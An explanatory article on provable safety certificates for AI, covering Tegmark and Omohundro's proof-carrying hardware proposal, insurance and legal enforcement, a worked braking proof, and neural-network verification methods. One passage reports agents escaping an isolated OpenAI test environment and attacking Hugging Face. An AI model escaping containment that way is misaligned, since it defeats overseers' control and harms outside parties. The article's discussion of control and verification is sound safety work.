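# Provable safety certificates for AI systems, and whether uncertified systems could be made uninsurable or illegal

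## The proposal to require proofs of safety

A provable safety certificate for an AI system is a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the system meets a stated safety requirement. Engineers have produced such proofs for a few small, critical pieces of software, including the operating-system kernel seL4. Some AI researchers want to require a proof before any powerful AI can run. The question is whether society could refuse to run, insure or permit AI systems that lack one.

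Developers and manufacturers in high-risk industries already have to show that risk stays below an acceptable level, as *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes, and regulators often want positive evidence of safety even for infant cribs. The proposal for AI is new in requiring that this evidence be a proof. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, founder of the company Beneficial AI Research, gave the proposal its best-known form, in which powerful hardware would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance.

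### Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

A safety proof shows that a system meets a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. Some specifications are easy to write, such as one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. "Don't harm humans" is much harder to specify, and they offer no formula for it, but they argue that cybersecurity and other well-defined problems give researchers plenty to prove in the meantime. If the requirement concerns the world outside the computer, the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For example, a proof that a drone never flies into a building depends on assumptions about wind, motors and the position of the buildings.

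A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Formal verification means giving a formal proof that a system meets its specification.

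Finding a proof is harder than checking it. For comparison, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes many attempts by hand, while confirming that 83 and 97 do so takes one multiplication. With proofs the gap can be enormous, because the number of possible strings of symbols grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest breaking a proof into pieces. In their simplified arithmetic, a proof of length $2n$ has $2^{2n}$ candidates, but two separate proofs of length $n$ have only $2^n + 2^n$ between them. With $n = 20$, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion. This reduction depends on guessing a good halfway point, which they think language models may be able to do.

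Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people can rely on a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. An AI system that is far more capable than its overseers, or hostile to them, might write a proof too long for anyone to read, but the checker will still reject it if any step fails. People have to understand the specification and the checker, but they do not have to read the proof.

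A proof certificate is a machine-checkable record that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. Ammann (2026) notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research programme, that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question and not another.

### How a proof differs from a test or an audit

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in December 2023, Tegmark (2023) described a toy case that shows how proof differs from testing. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a small neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then extracted the procedure the network had learned and wrote it as Python code. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the code adds correctly for any numbers, including those absent from the training data. Testing could not have established this,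 because there are $2^{64}$ ways to pair two 32-bit numbers, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The proof covers only the extracted code, and leaves open whether the network itself would make a mistake on some input.

Other certificates for AI, here called audit certificates, rest on tests or audits and don't require a mathematical proof. Fortune (2025) reported on AIUC, a start-up with its own standard for AI agents. Independent auditors try to make an agent fail, hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously, and AIUC sells insurance at a price that reflects how safe the agent is found to be. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that would compete, under government licence, to certify AI developers against safety outcomes set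 by the state.

Proof has the advantage of covering every case in its model, whereas a successful test covers only the cases that somebody tried. But an auditor examines the actual system, in something like its actual setting, and can look for harms that nobody has managed to define mathematically. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that evaluations are necessary. They object that evaluations can reveal problems but can never establish that there are none.

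Some people who are just as worried about AI think the demand for proof is a mistake. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence, answers no to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" It argues that a proof about behaviour in the real world relies on beliefs about how the world works, which might be wrong, so a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. This objection is strong against such sweeping claims but much weaker against a proof that a program adds correctly, which relies on few assumptions, most of which engineers can check.

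### What Tegmark and Omohundro proposed

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its properties and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, which rules out certain mix-ups between kinds of data. They want to extend it to the safety requirements of advanced AI because they expect machine learning to find proofs too complex for humans to write. The work involves discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would do most of this, but humans would keep charge of the specification.

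Proof-carrying code doesn't protect anyone if computers also run code without proofs. So the plan adds "provably compliant hardware", meaning devices that provably meet their own specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that executes only proof-carrying code. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks an action against a specification before the action happens. "Provable meta-contracts" control how people may create or change those contracts, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

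*Regulating AGI* (Omohundro, 2025) describes how a provable contract works. The AI system proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action obeys the contract. The hardware checks the proof and carries out the action if and only if the proof holds. A provable contract is therefore a form of runtime gate, a mechanism outside the AI that checks each proposed action and blocks those that fail.

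Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design system would not release a design without a proof that it was safe for humans. The chips in the data centre would not run an uncertified AI program, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would start without a proof of safety. The group would have to get past all four barriers.

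Tegmark and Omohundro say compliance would not depend on fear of a court, because violations would be physically impossible. That is a very large claim about hardware, and their own list of unsolved problems includes tamper detection, trustworthy sensors and hidden back doors in chips. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) later suggested a modest trial, designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. One commenter called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet up to 10,000 dollars that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. In the same discussion, a researcher who supports the agenda but thinks its advocates oversell it asked what safety specification for a biology laboratory would block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the work of the biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt. Tegmark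 and Omohundro do not answer that question, although the virus scenario requires an answer.

They compare their policy proposal to the regulation of medicines. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first satisfy government-appointed experts at the Food and Drug Administration that the drug meets safety standards. Developers of potentially harmful AI would face a similar requirement, but it would be enforced automatically, because the law would oblige every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it ran only code with a proof of compliance. Tegmark was blunter in the December 2023 talk, saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work, "should be illegal" without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones.

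Drug trials are a good precedent for making the seller show that a product is safe, but not for demanding a mathematical proof. They are tests in which researchers count the side effects among participants and estimate the risk for everyone else. Tegmark's fallback of quantitative bounds is much closer to what drug regulators require.

Tegmark and Omohundro say the most contentious part of their plan is that powerful certified systems would generally not be neural networks. They consider the insides of a language model too messy to verify easily. In their view, a neural network is powerful because of how it learns. Its output changes smoothly as its internal numbers change, so training can improve it in small steps, which isn't possible when searching through all possible ordinary programs. After training, the network is only one of many ways to carry out the same computation. Developers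 could therefore train a network and then move what it has learned into ordinary code, either by having an AI system write the code directly or by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance.

Binary addition is weak evidence for that last expectation. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, gives a counterexample: a physicist can usually program an algorithm to steer a rocket, but cannot write down the image processing that lets people recognise their mothers. The document therefore classes converting learned algorithms into verified code as a form of capability reduction, at least where the code captures only part of what the system knows. Tegmark's partial reply is that most of the numbers inside a large language model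 store facts, so developers might separate a huge database from the much smaller set of algorithms that need a proof. In 2023 this was a prediction about what researchers would find.

### Who has taken up the idea

The research programme has attracted far more support than the legal requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) broadened provable safety into a family of methods that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. The paper has 17 authors, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The physicist Anthony Aguirre endorsed the idea in *Keep The Future Human* (2025), with the caveat that it currently works for quite short programs and simple properties.

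More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the Singapore conference in April 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes. The resulting document lists "guaranteed safety by design" and formal verification among its research priorities. It also states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. The organisers left policy research out of its scope, so it does not endorse a ban on uncertified AI.

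In 2024, the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set out to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann reports, timely international agreement looked less likely. The programme turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification, because AI had advanced faster than its planners expected. The largest change is that the agency no longer counts on governments agreeing to require verification.

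### How and when a requirement could apply

A government could set safety requirements by law. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sets out what such a law might contain, with rules that depend on how many of three traits a system is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one would need a safety audit, and a system strong in two would need an approved estimate showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. Only AGI, which is strong in all three, would need formal verification, certified by national authorities. The required properties would include cybersecurity, robustness to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove.

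If courts make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, developers have a financial reason to take care, and an insurer who takes over that risk has a reason to set conditions. Insurers have long monitored their customers and enforced private safety standards, as a separate LawAI post on insurance explains. An insurer could charge more for a system without a certificate or refuse to cover it, and where the law or business partners require insurance, a refusal comes close to a ban. Insurance can also weaken developers' incentive to take care, since the insurer bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' positive influence on safety outweighs this effect.

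Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the customers' claimed safety controls exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A proof certificate might help, because an insurer could run the checker instead of relying on the customer's word, at least for the property proved. The insurer would still have to estimate how often other failures would occur.

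Hardware enforcement stops an uncertified program or action before it does harm. Omohundro prefers it because liability fails when nobody can trace a harmful system to its source, and people can already download open models and modify them anonymously. But chip makers have little reason to build such hardware voluntarily, so a law would probably have to require it.

A safety requirement could restrict which systems developers may build, which they may run in the laboratory, or which they may release. This choice matters as much as how the requirement is enforced. The Future of Life Institute would require a proof only for deployment. A developer would need government approval of a safety and security plan before training an AGI, but could then build and test the system without a proof. A proof at deployment would come too late if the main danger is that a system escapes control during development.

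Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would require proofs from the first run, including for experiments, but their plan needs unproved neural networks to run in order to discover the algorithms. They ask for proofs of "risk-commensurate specifications", which presumably allows this. Developers might have to prove only that a training run cannot reach anything outside its own machines, a much narrower property than good behaviour in the world.

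## How a proof certificate is made and checked

Making a proof certificate starts with choosing the property to prove. The developer then writes it as a specification, models the system's surroundings and looks for a proof. Anyone who relies on the certificate has to check the proof, confirm that it concerns the exact system in use, and get a new certificate after any change that the old one does not cover. A car approaching an obstacle is a simple example that illustrates all these steps.

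### Choosing a property and writing the specification

Most safety requirements are claims that something never happens. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI ran agents built on an unreleased model inside an isolated test environment. The agents got out through the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but it needed to know that no way out existed, which testing could not show. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes this limit in logical terms. The claim that no way out exists is a $\Pi_1$ statement because it covers every case, and only a proof can establish it. Its negation is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, which a single working escape proves.

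A requirement written in everyday language can usually be read as several different properties. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of "the robot does not collide with anything". Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Passive safety covers moving obstacles too, but requires only that the robot is stationary if one hits it, since a parked robot cannot prevent someone from driving into it. A robot could satisfy this by stopping right in front of a vehicle that has no time to brake, so "passive friendly" safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. A proof of static safety does not establish either of the others, so somebody has to decide what the robot is responsible for before work on the proof can start.

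For the car, the property will be static safety on a straight road, which means the gap between the car and a stationary obstacle never falls below zero.

### Modelling the car and finding the proof

The world model uses basic physics. Let $v$ be the car's speed and $b$ its deceleration under full braking. The car takes $v/b$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, so it travels $v^2/(2b)$. The model also assumes that the controller, the program that drives the car, has exact values for the speed and the gap and makes a new decision every half second.

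A car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. The controller therefore has to maintain a stronger condition than the specification: the gap must be at least the stopping distance, $v^2/(2b)$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is its braking deceleration. The controller may always brake fully, but before each decision it calculates where any other action would leave the car half a second later, and allows that action only if the condition would still hold.

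Suppose the car starts at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 60 m from the obstacle, with $b = 5$ m/s².

| Action | Speed afterwards | Gap afterwards | Stopping distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 20 m/s | 60 m | 40 m | Safe to start |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second | 21 m/s | 49.75 m | 44.1 m | Accepted |
| Accelerate again | 22 m/s | 39 m | 48.4 m | Refused |
| Brake fully instead | 18.5 m/s | 39.88 m | 34.23 m | Accepted |

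After the first acceleration, even holding a steady 21 m/s would leave only 39.25 m of the 44.1 m needed to stop, so the controller has to slow the car down. Under full braking, each metre travelled shortens both the gap and the stopping distance by one metre, so the margin between them stays at 5.65 m and the car stops that far from the obstacle.

These are only a few checks, but they follow a pattern that proves the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, explain the method in a tutorial for KeYmaera, a program for proving properties of machines under computer control. The method needs an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start, that every permitted step preserves, and that implies the requirement. The car's condition qualifies:

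- It is true at the start, because 60 m is more than 40 m.
- Every permitted step preserves it. The controller refuses any other action that would break it, and full braking keeps the margin constant.
- It implies the requirement. A stopping distance is never negative, so a gap at least that large is never negative either.

If the condition holds after one step, it holds after every later step. It also holds between decisions. While the car accelerates, the gap shrinks and the stopping distance grows, so the worst moment is the end of the half second. The controller always has a safe action because it can always brake. A car whose gap exactly equals its stopping distance would stop just touching the obstacle, so Mitsch and colleagues require the gap to be strictly larger.

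They used KeYmaera to prove a more general version, for a robot that steers along curves, with letters in place of numbers. Before it accelerates, the robot needs a gap larger than

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}T^2 + Tv\right)$$

where $A$ is the maximum acceleration and $T$ is the longest time until the next decision. The first term is the stopping distance at the current speed. The second covers the distance travelled while accelerating and the extra distance needed to lose the added speed. With the car's numbers the formula gives 54.35 m at the start, which the 60 m gap covers, and 59.15 m after the first acceleration, when only 49.75 m is left. One proof serves for every vehicle that fits the model, whatever its brakes.

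Finding the right invariant is often the difficult part. No program can find a proof for every system of this kind, so KeYmaera searches automatically and a person guides it when it gets stuck. AI models can increasingly propose proofs too, but Kang and Kim show that however good the model is, and whatever limit the developer sets on the search, it will fail to find proofs for infinitely many provable statements. A failed search therefore does not show that no proof exists. A law that banned every uncertified system would probably ban some safe ones because nobody had found the proof.

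A faulty controller can also be proved safe. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) shows this with models of a car in KeYmaera X, a later version of the tool. One model assumes that any obstacle will be far enough away for the car to brake in time, so the proof can succeed even if the controller is careless.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The car example has the three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues require of a "guaranteed safe" AI system: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification within the world model. The specification should reflect how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible.

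The formal definition starts with a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action the system might take next, given everything it has observed and done so far. A world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification $\psi$ gives the policy and world model a score, $\psi(\pi, m)$, between 0 and 1. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. For the car, $\pi$ is the controller and $m$ models the physics. The score could be 1 if no permitted sequence of decisions leads to a collision and 0 otherwise, and only 1 would be acceptable.

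The world model returns a set of distributions because sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by specifying a range of things a person might do, without saying how likely each one is, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Mitsch and colleagues do the same for moving obstacles, which may go in any direction at any speed up to a maximum. Allowing for every case makes the system less useful. If something might come towards the car at 5 m/s, the gap the car needs before accelerating rises from 54.35 m to 77.85 m, and the controller would block even the first acceleration. The benefit is passive safety, which means the car will have stopped before anything reaches it.

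A guarantee can also be weaker than an absolute proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised tests to automated tools that look inside the system for ways to make it fail. At levels 6 and 7, a search for failures would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much is left to cover when the search stops. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and includes proofs that this probability is zero within the model. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves.

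They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They think level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since a proof checker can read it. Few machines are completely safe, so it is often more realistic to aim for a limit above zero on the rate of harm. A specification for the car might allow, say, one collision per hundred million kilometres, but the proof would then need trustworthy probabilities for brake failures and sensor errors.

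World models have a separate ranking, from level 0, with no explicit model, to level 5, where the property holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics is at level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to reach level 4 or 5. That seems generous for the car because, although its equations follow from physics, its value of $b$ depends on the tyres and the road surface.

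Doubt about the model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is one in a million for each half second of driving. After an hour, or 7,200 steps, the guarantee is still 99.3%, but after 300 hours it has dropped to about 12%. These figures are lower limits, since the model can be wrong without the car crashing, but they show how much a guarantee can weaken over time even when the model is very accurate. One remedy is to approve a system for a limited period and shut it down, or put it into a safe mode, unless it passes verification again.

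### Checking the proof and tying it to the program

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed proof-carrying code to let small programs run safely inside an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. Some programs run much faster there, but a faulty or malicious one could do great damage. The usual protections check the program's actions while it runs, which slows it down. Necula and Lee wanted the kernel to check a proof once, before running the program, and then let it run at full speed.

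The recipient, in this case the kernel, first publishes a safety policy. The policy includes rules for turning any program into a logical statement that the program is safe, the axioms a proof may use, and the conditions that will hold when the program starts. In one example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read its own entry but change the data only if the tag is not zero. The program's author applies the rules, working backwards from the last instruction, and gets a statement that every read and write will obey the policy. The author then proves the statement and sends the proof with the program.

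The kernel itself derives the statement to be proved from the program it has received, then checks that the proof establishes that statement. If somebody has altered the program on the way, the statement will almost certainly be different and the proof will fail the check. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy, so the kernel can safely run it. The kernel needs neither a digital signature nor a trusted third party.

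Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. Their theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no human help, and the kernel could check one in 1 to 3 milliseconds, using a checker of about five pages of C code. The filters ran about ten times faster than filters in a standard system that interprets them step by step. For one filter, the time saved made up for the initial check after 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic. But these were tiny programs, with 8 to 47 instructions and no loops, and the policy mainly restricted which parts of memory they could use.

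This way of tying a proof to a program works because the recipient has the program and is about to run it. A regulator checking what runs in a company's data centre does not have the program and will not be the one running it, and the company may want to keep it secret. Ammann points to work on supply-chain security, confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs, but says these methods still need adapting. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a cryptographic version of proof-carrying code for the actions of AI agents. The agent submits each action with a short certificate that the action obeys a published policy, and the recipient can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data.

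A certificate for a physical system, such as a car, covers more than its software. An inspector can use a computer to check the software against the proof, but has to measure the brakes on the car itself.

### Renewing the certificate

A new version of a program generally needs a new proof, but developers can reduce the work by proving only what matters for safety. The car's proof does not depend on how the controller chooses among the permitted actions, so the manufacturer could replace that part of the software, even with a neural network, and keep the proof as long as the braking check stayed in place. Mitsch and colleagues deliberately leave such choices open so that a better sensor or a faster algorithm does not necessarily require a new proof. For larger systems, Ammann describes plans for a database of proofs that would check each addition without rechecking the rest.

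Changes outside the program are easier to miss. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 100 m to stop, but the obstacle is 60 m away. The checks rely on the condition being true at the start, and it was false, so the guarantee was never valid. A controller still using 5 m/s² would accept the first acceleration, refuse the second, brake fully and hit the obstacle at about 15.6 m/s (56 km/h). Without the wrongly accepted acceleration, the car would have hit it at about 12.6 m/s.

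The proof is valid for any value of $b$, but the engineers supplied the wrong one. With $b = 2$, the same mathematics shows that a car 60 m from an obstacle must not exceed about 15.5 m/s, even if it brakes at once. Mitsch and colleagues note that $b$ can be either the minimum deceleration the brakes are specified to deliver or the deceleration they can achieve on the current terrain. Always assuming a wet road would make the car needlessly slow in dry weather, but adjusting $b$ to the conditions would make the guarantee depend on an additional sensor.

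Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong. They add that a car needs a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state, because switching off the controller would be dangerous. But on the wet road, a monitor that detected the poor grip only when the car braked would be too late, because the car would already have too little room to stop. The monitor would have to detect it earlier, while the car was going slowly or the road ahead was clear.

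### What designers, testers and regulators can learn from a certificate

A designer can use the formula in the certificate to compare improvements. At 20 m/s, the controller's half-second interval and the acceleration it allows account for 14.35 m of the 54.35 m gap. Having the controller decide twice as often would shorten the gap by about 7.3 m, roughly as much as improving the brakes from 5 to 6 m/s². Quesel and colleagues advise engineers to record the invariant alongside the design because it documents important information about the system's behavior. Someone who later wants to loosen the braking check can then see what depends on it.

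A tester can stop trying combinations of speed and distance and concentrate on the assumptions: how well the car brakes with worn tyres or a full load, whether the controller ever takes longer than half a second, and how far the sensors misjudge the gap. The tester should also check whether the finished software does what the model assumes. For this reason, Mitsch and colleagues regard testing and proof as complementary.

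A regulator can see what the developer promises and under what conditions, and can dispute either. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to other safety-critical industries, where developers must state the assumptions behind their risk estimates and regulators can reject them. The regulator might restrict the car to dry roads or insist on a lower value of $b$. It might also object that the certificate covers only stationary obstacles, which leaves out most of what happens in traffic. A certificate for following another car would need further assumptions. The proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) relies on a limit to how hard the car in front can brake, and a regulator could reasonably ask where that figure came from.

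Ammann expects that as computers do more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. For the car, an auditor would need to know enough about tyres to question the value of $b$.

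## Proving properties of a trained neural network

In the car example, the proof followed a rule that an engineer had written. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from training, which adjusts thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well on a set of examples. Training doesn't aim at a specification, so the finished network may meet one, narrowly miss it, or fail badly on inputs that nobody tried. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered it impossible for people to reason through a large network by hand. A computer can still treat the network as one very large formula and try to prove properties of it.

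### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues studied networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which are very common. A ReLU adds up the values it receives from the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight. It passes on the total if positive and 0 otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Each unit is therefore either on or off. If every unit's state were fixed, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which computers handle quickly. But a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

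The verifier must decide whether any input in a given range makes the network violate a given property. Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input that causes it. Finding one, or showing that none exists, can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle, because ReLUs can act as logic gates. For example, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ is an "or" gate, equal to 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. With enough gates, one can build a network whose output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution.

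Unless P = NP, which few experts believe, the theorem rules out a verifier that is always fast and always gives a definite, correct answer. If NP and its complementary class co-NP differ, as most experts expect, some safe networks also have no short proof of safety that could serve as a certificate, so even a more capable AI could not find one.

However, this result applies to the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues' program often had to guess the states of only about a tenth of the units, and the rest followed from those. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, or accept a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

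### Bounding the output

The method that takes the least computation uses intervals. The verifier takes the lowest and highest value of each input and works out the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer. This method ignores the fact that two units may depend on the same input.

Suppose $x$ lies between -1 and 1, and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with a separate unit computing each term. Then $y$ is always 0. But each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting one interval from the other gives a range of -1 to 1 for $y$. The range is too wide because the verifier allows one unit to output 1 while the other outputs 0, which no value of $x$ can produce.

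Linear bounds keep $x$ in the calculation. If a unit's input $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

$$\lambda z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, $y$ is at most $(x+1)/2 - x/2 = 1/2$, and by the same argument at least $-1/2$. Any other slope gives a wider range, so good verifiers search for the best slope for each unit.

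If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. In the example, splitting at $x = 0$ proves that $y$ is always 0. When $x$ is positive, both units are on and $y = x - x = 0$. When $x$ is negative, both are off and $y = 0 - 0 = 0$.

| Method | Range for $y$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | -1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | -0.5 to 0.5 |
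| Intervals, after splitting at 0 | -1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, after splitting at 0 | exactly 0 |

If the specification requires $y$ to stay within 0.1 of zero, only the method in the last row proves it. The other methods would return "unknown", which doesn't mean that the network is unsafe. Splitting helps intervals much less, since the verifier would have to cut the positive half into 100 pieces to show that $y$ stays within 0.01 of zero.

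Bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried replacing linear bounds with intervals in part of the calculation to save memory. In their smallest networks the replacement wasn't needed and the bounds hardly moved. In networks with twice as many layers the bounds shifted by between 2.5 and 5.6, and in one with three times as many they shifted by more than 700. Linear bounds avoid most of this but need a lot of graphics-processor memory. Splitting can also make up for loose bounds, but each split can double the number of cases, so the amount of computation can again grow exponentially.

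### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on networks that are too large for these methods, because it only needs to run the network. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the "smoothed" classifier, and not to the original network.

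Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If $p$ is more than a half, no change to the input smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its straight-line distance. $R$ is the certified radius. The formula comes from finding the most fragile classifier consistent with $p$, which turns out to be one that divides the inputs along a flat boundary. That boundary lies exactly $R$ away.

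With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of about 0.01 to every value at once. A person would not notice such a change, so the certificate protects only against very subtle tampering.

The theorem's formula depends on $p$, which nobody knows exactly, so the developer has to estimate it from samples. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about $2.5\sigma$.

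### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested their program on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and both speeds. It scores five options: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

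Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties to prove. One is that the networks never advise carrying on when another aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions, and the program proved this for all 42 networks the property covered. Another is that the score for carrying on stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slower. The program proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on four others.

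The failures were also informative. One counterexample confirmed that a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers inspected the behaviour and decided it was acceptable, which meant the specification was wrong, or at least stricter than necessary.

These networks became a standard benchmark, which today's tools solve easily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017, but the methods are also much better.

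### The scale of verification in 2026

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 cases (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Violated | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
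| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Sensible advice | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Safety filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Rephrasing a sentence does not change its class | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Traffic-sign reader | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small image changes do not change the answer | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same | 18 | 0 | 18 |

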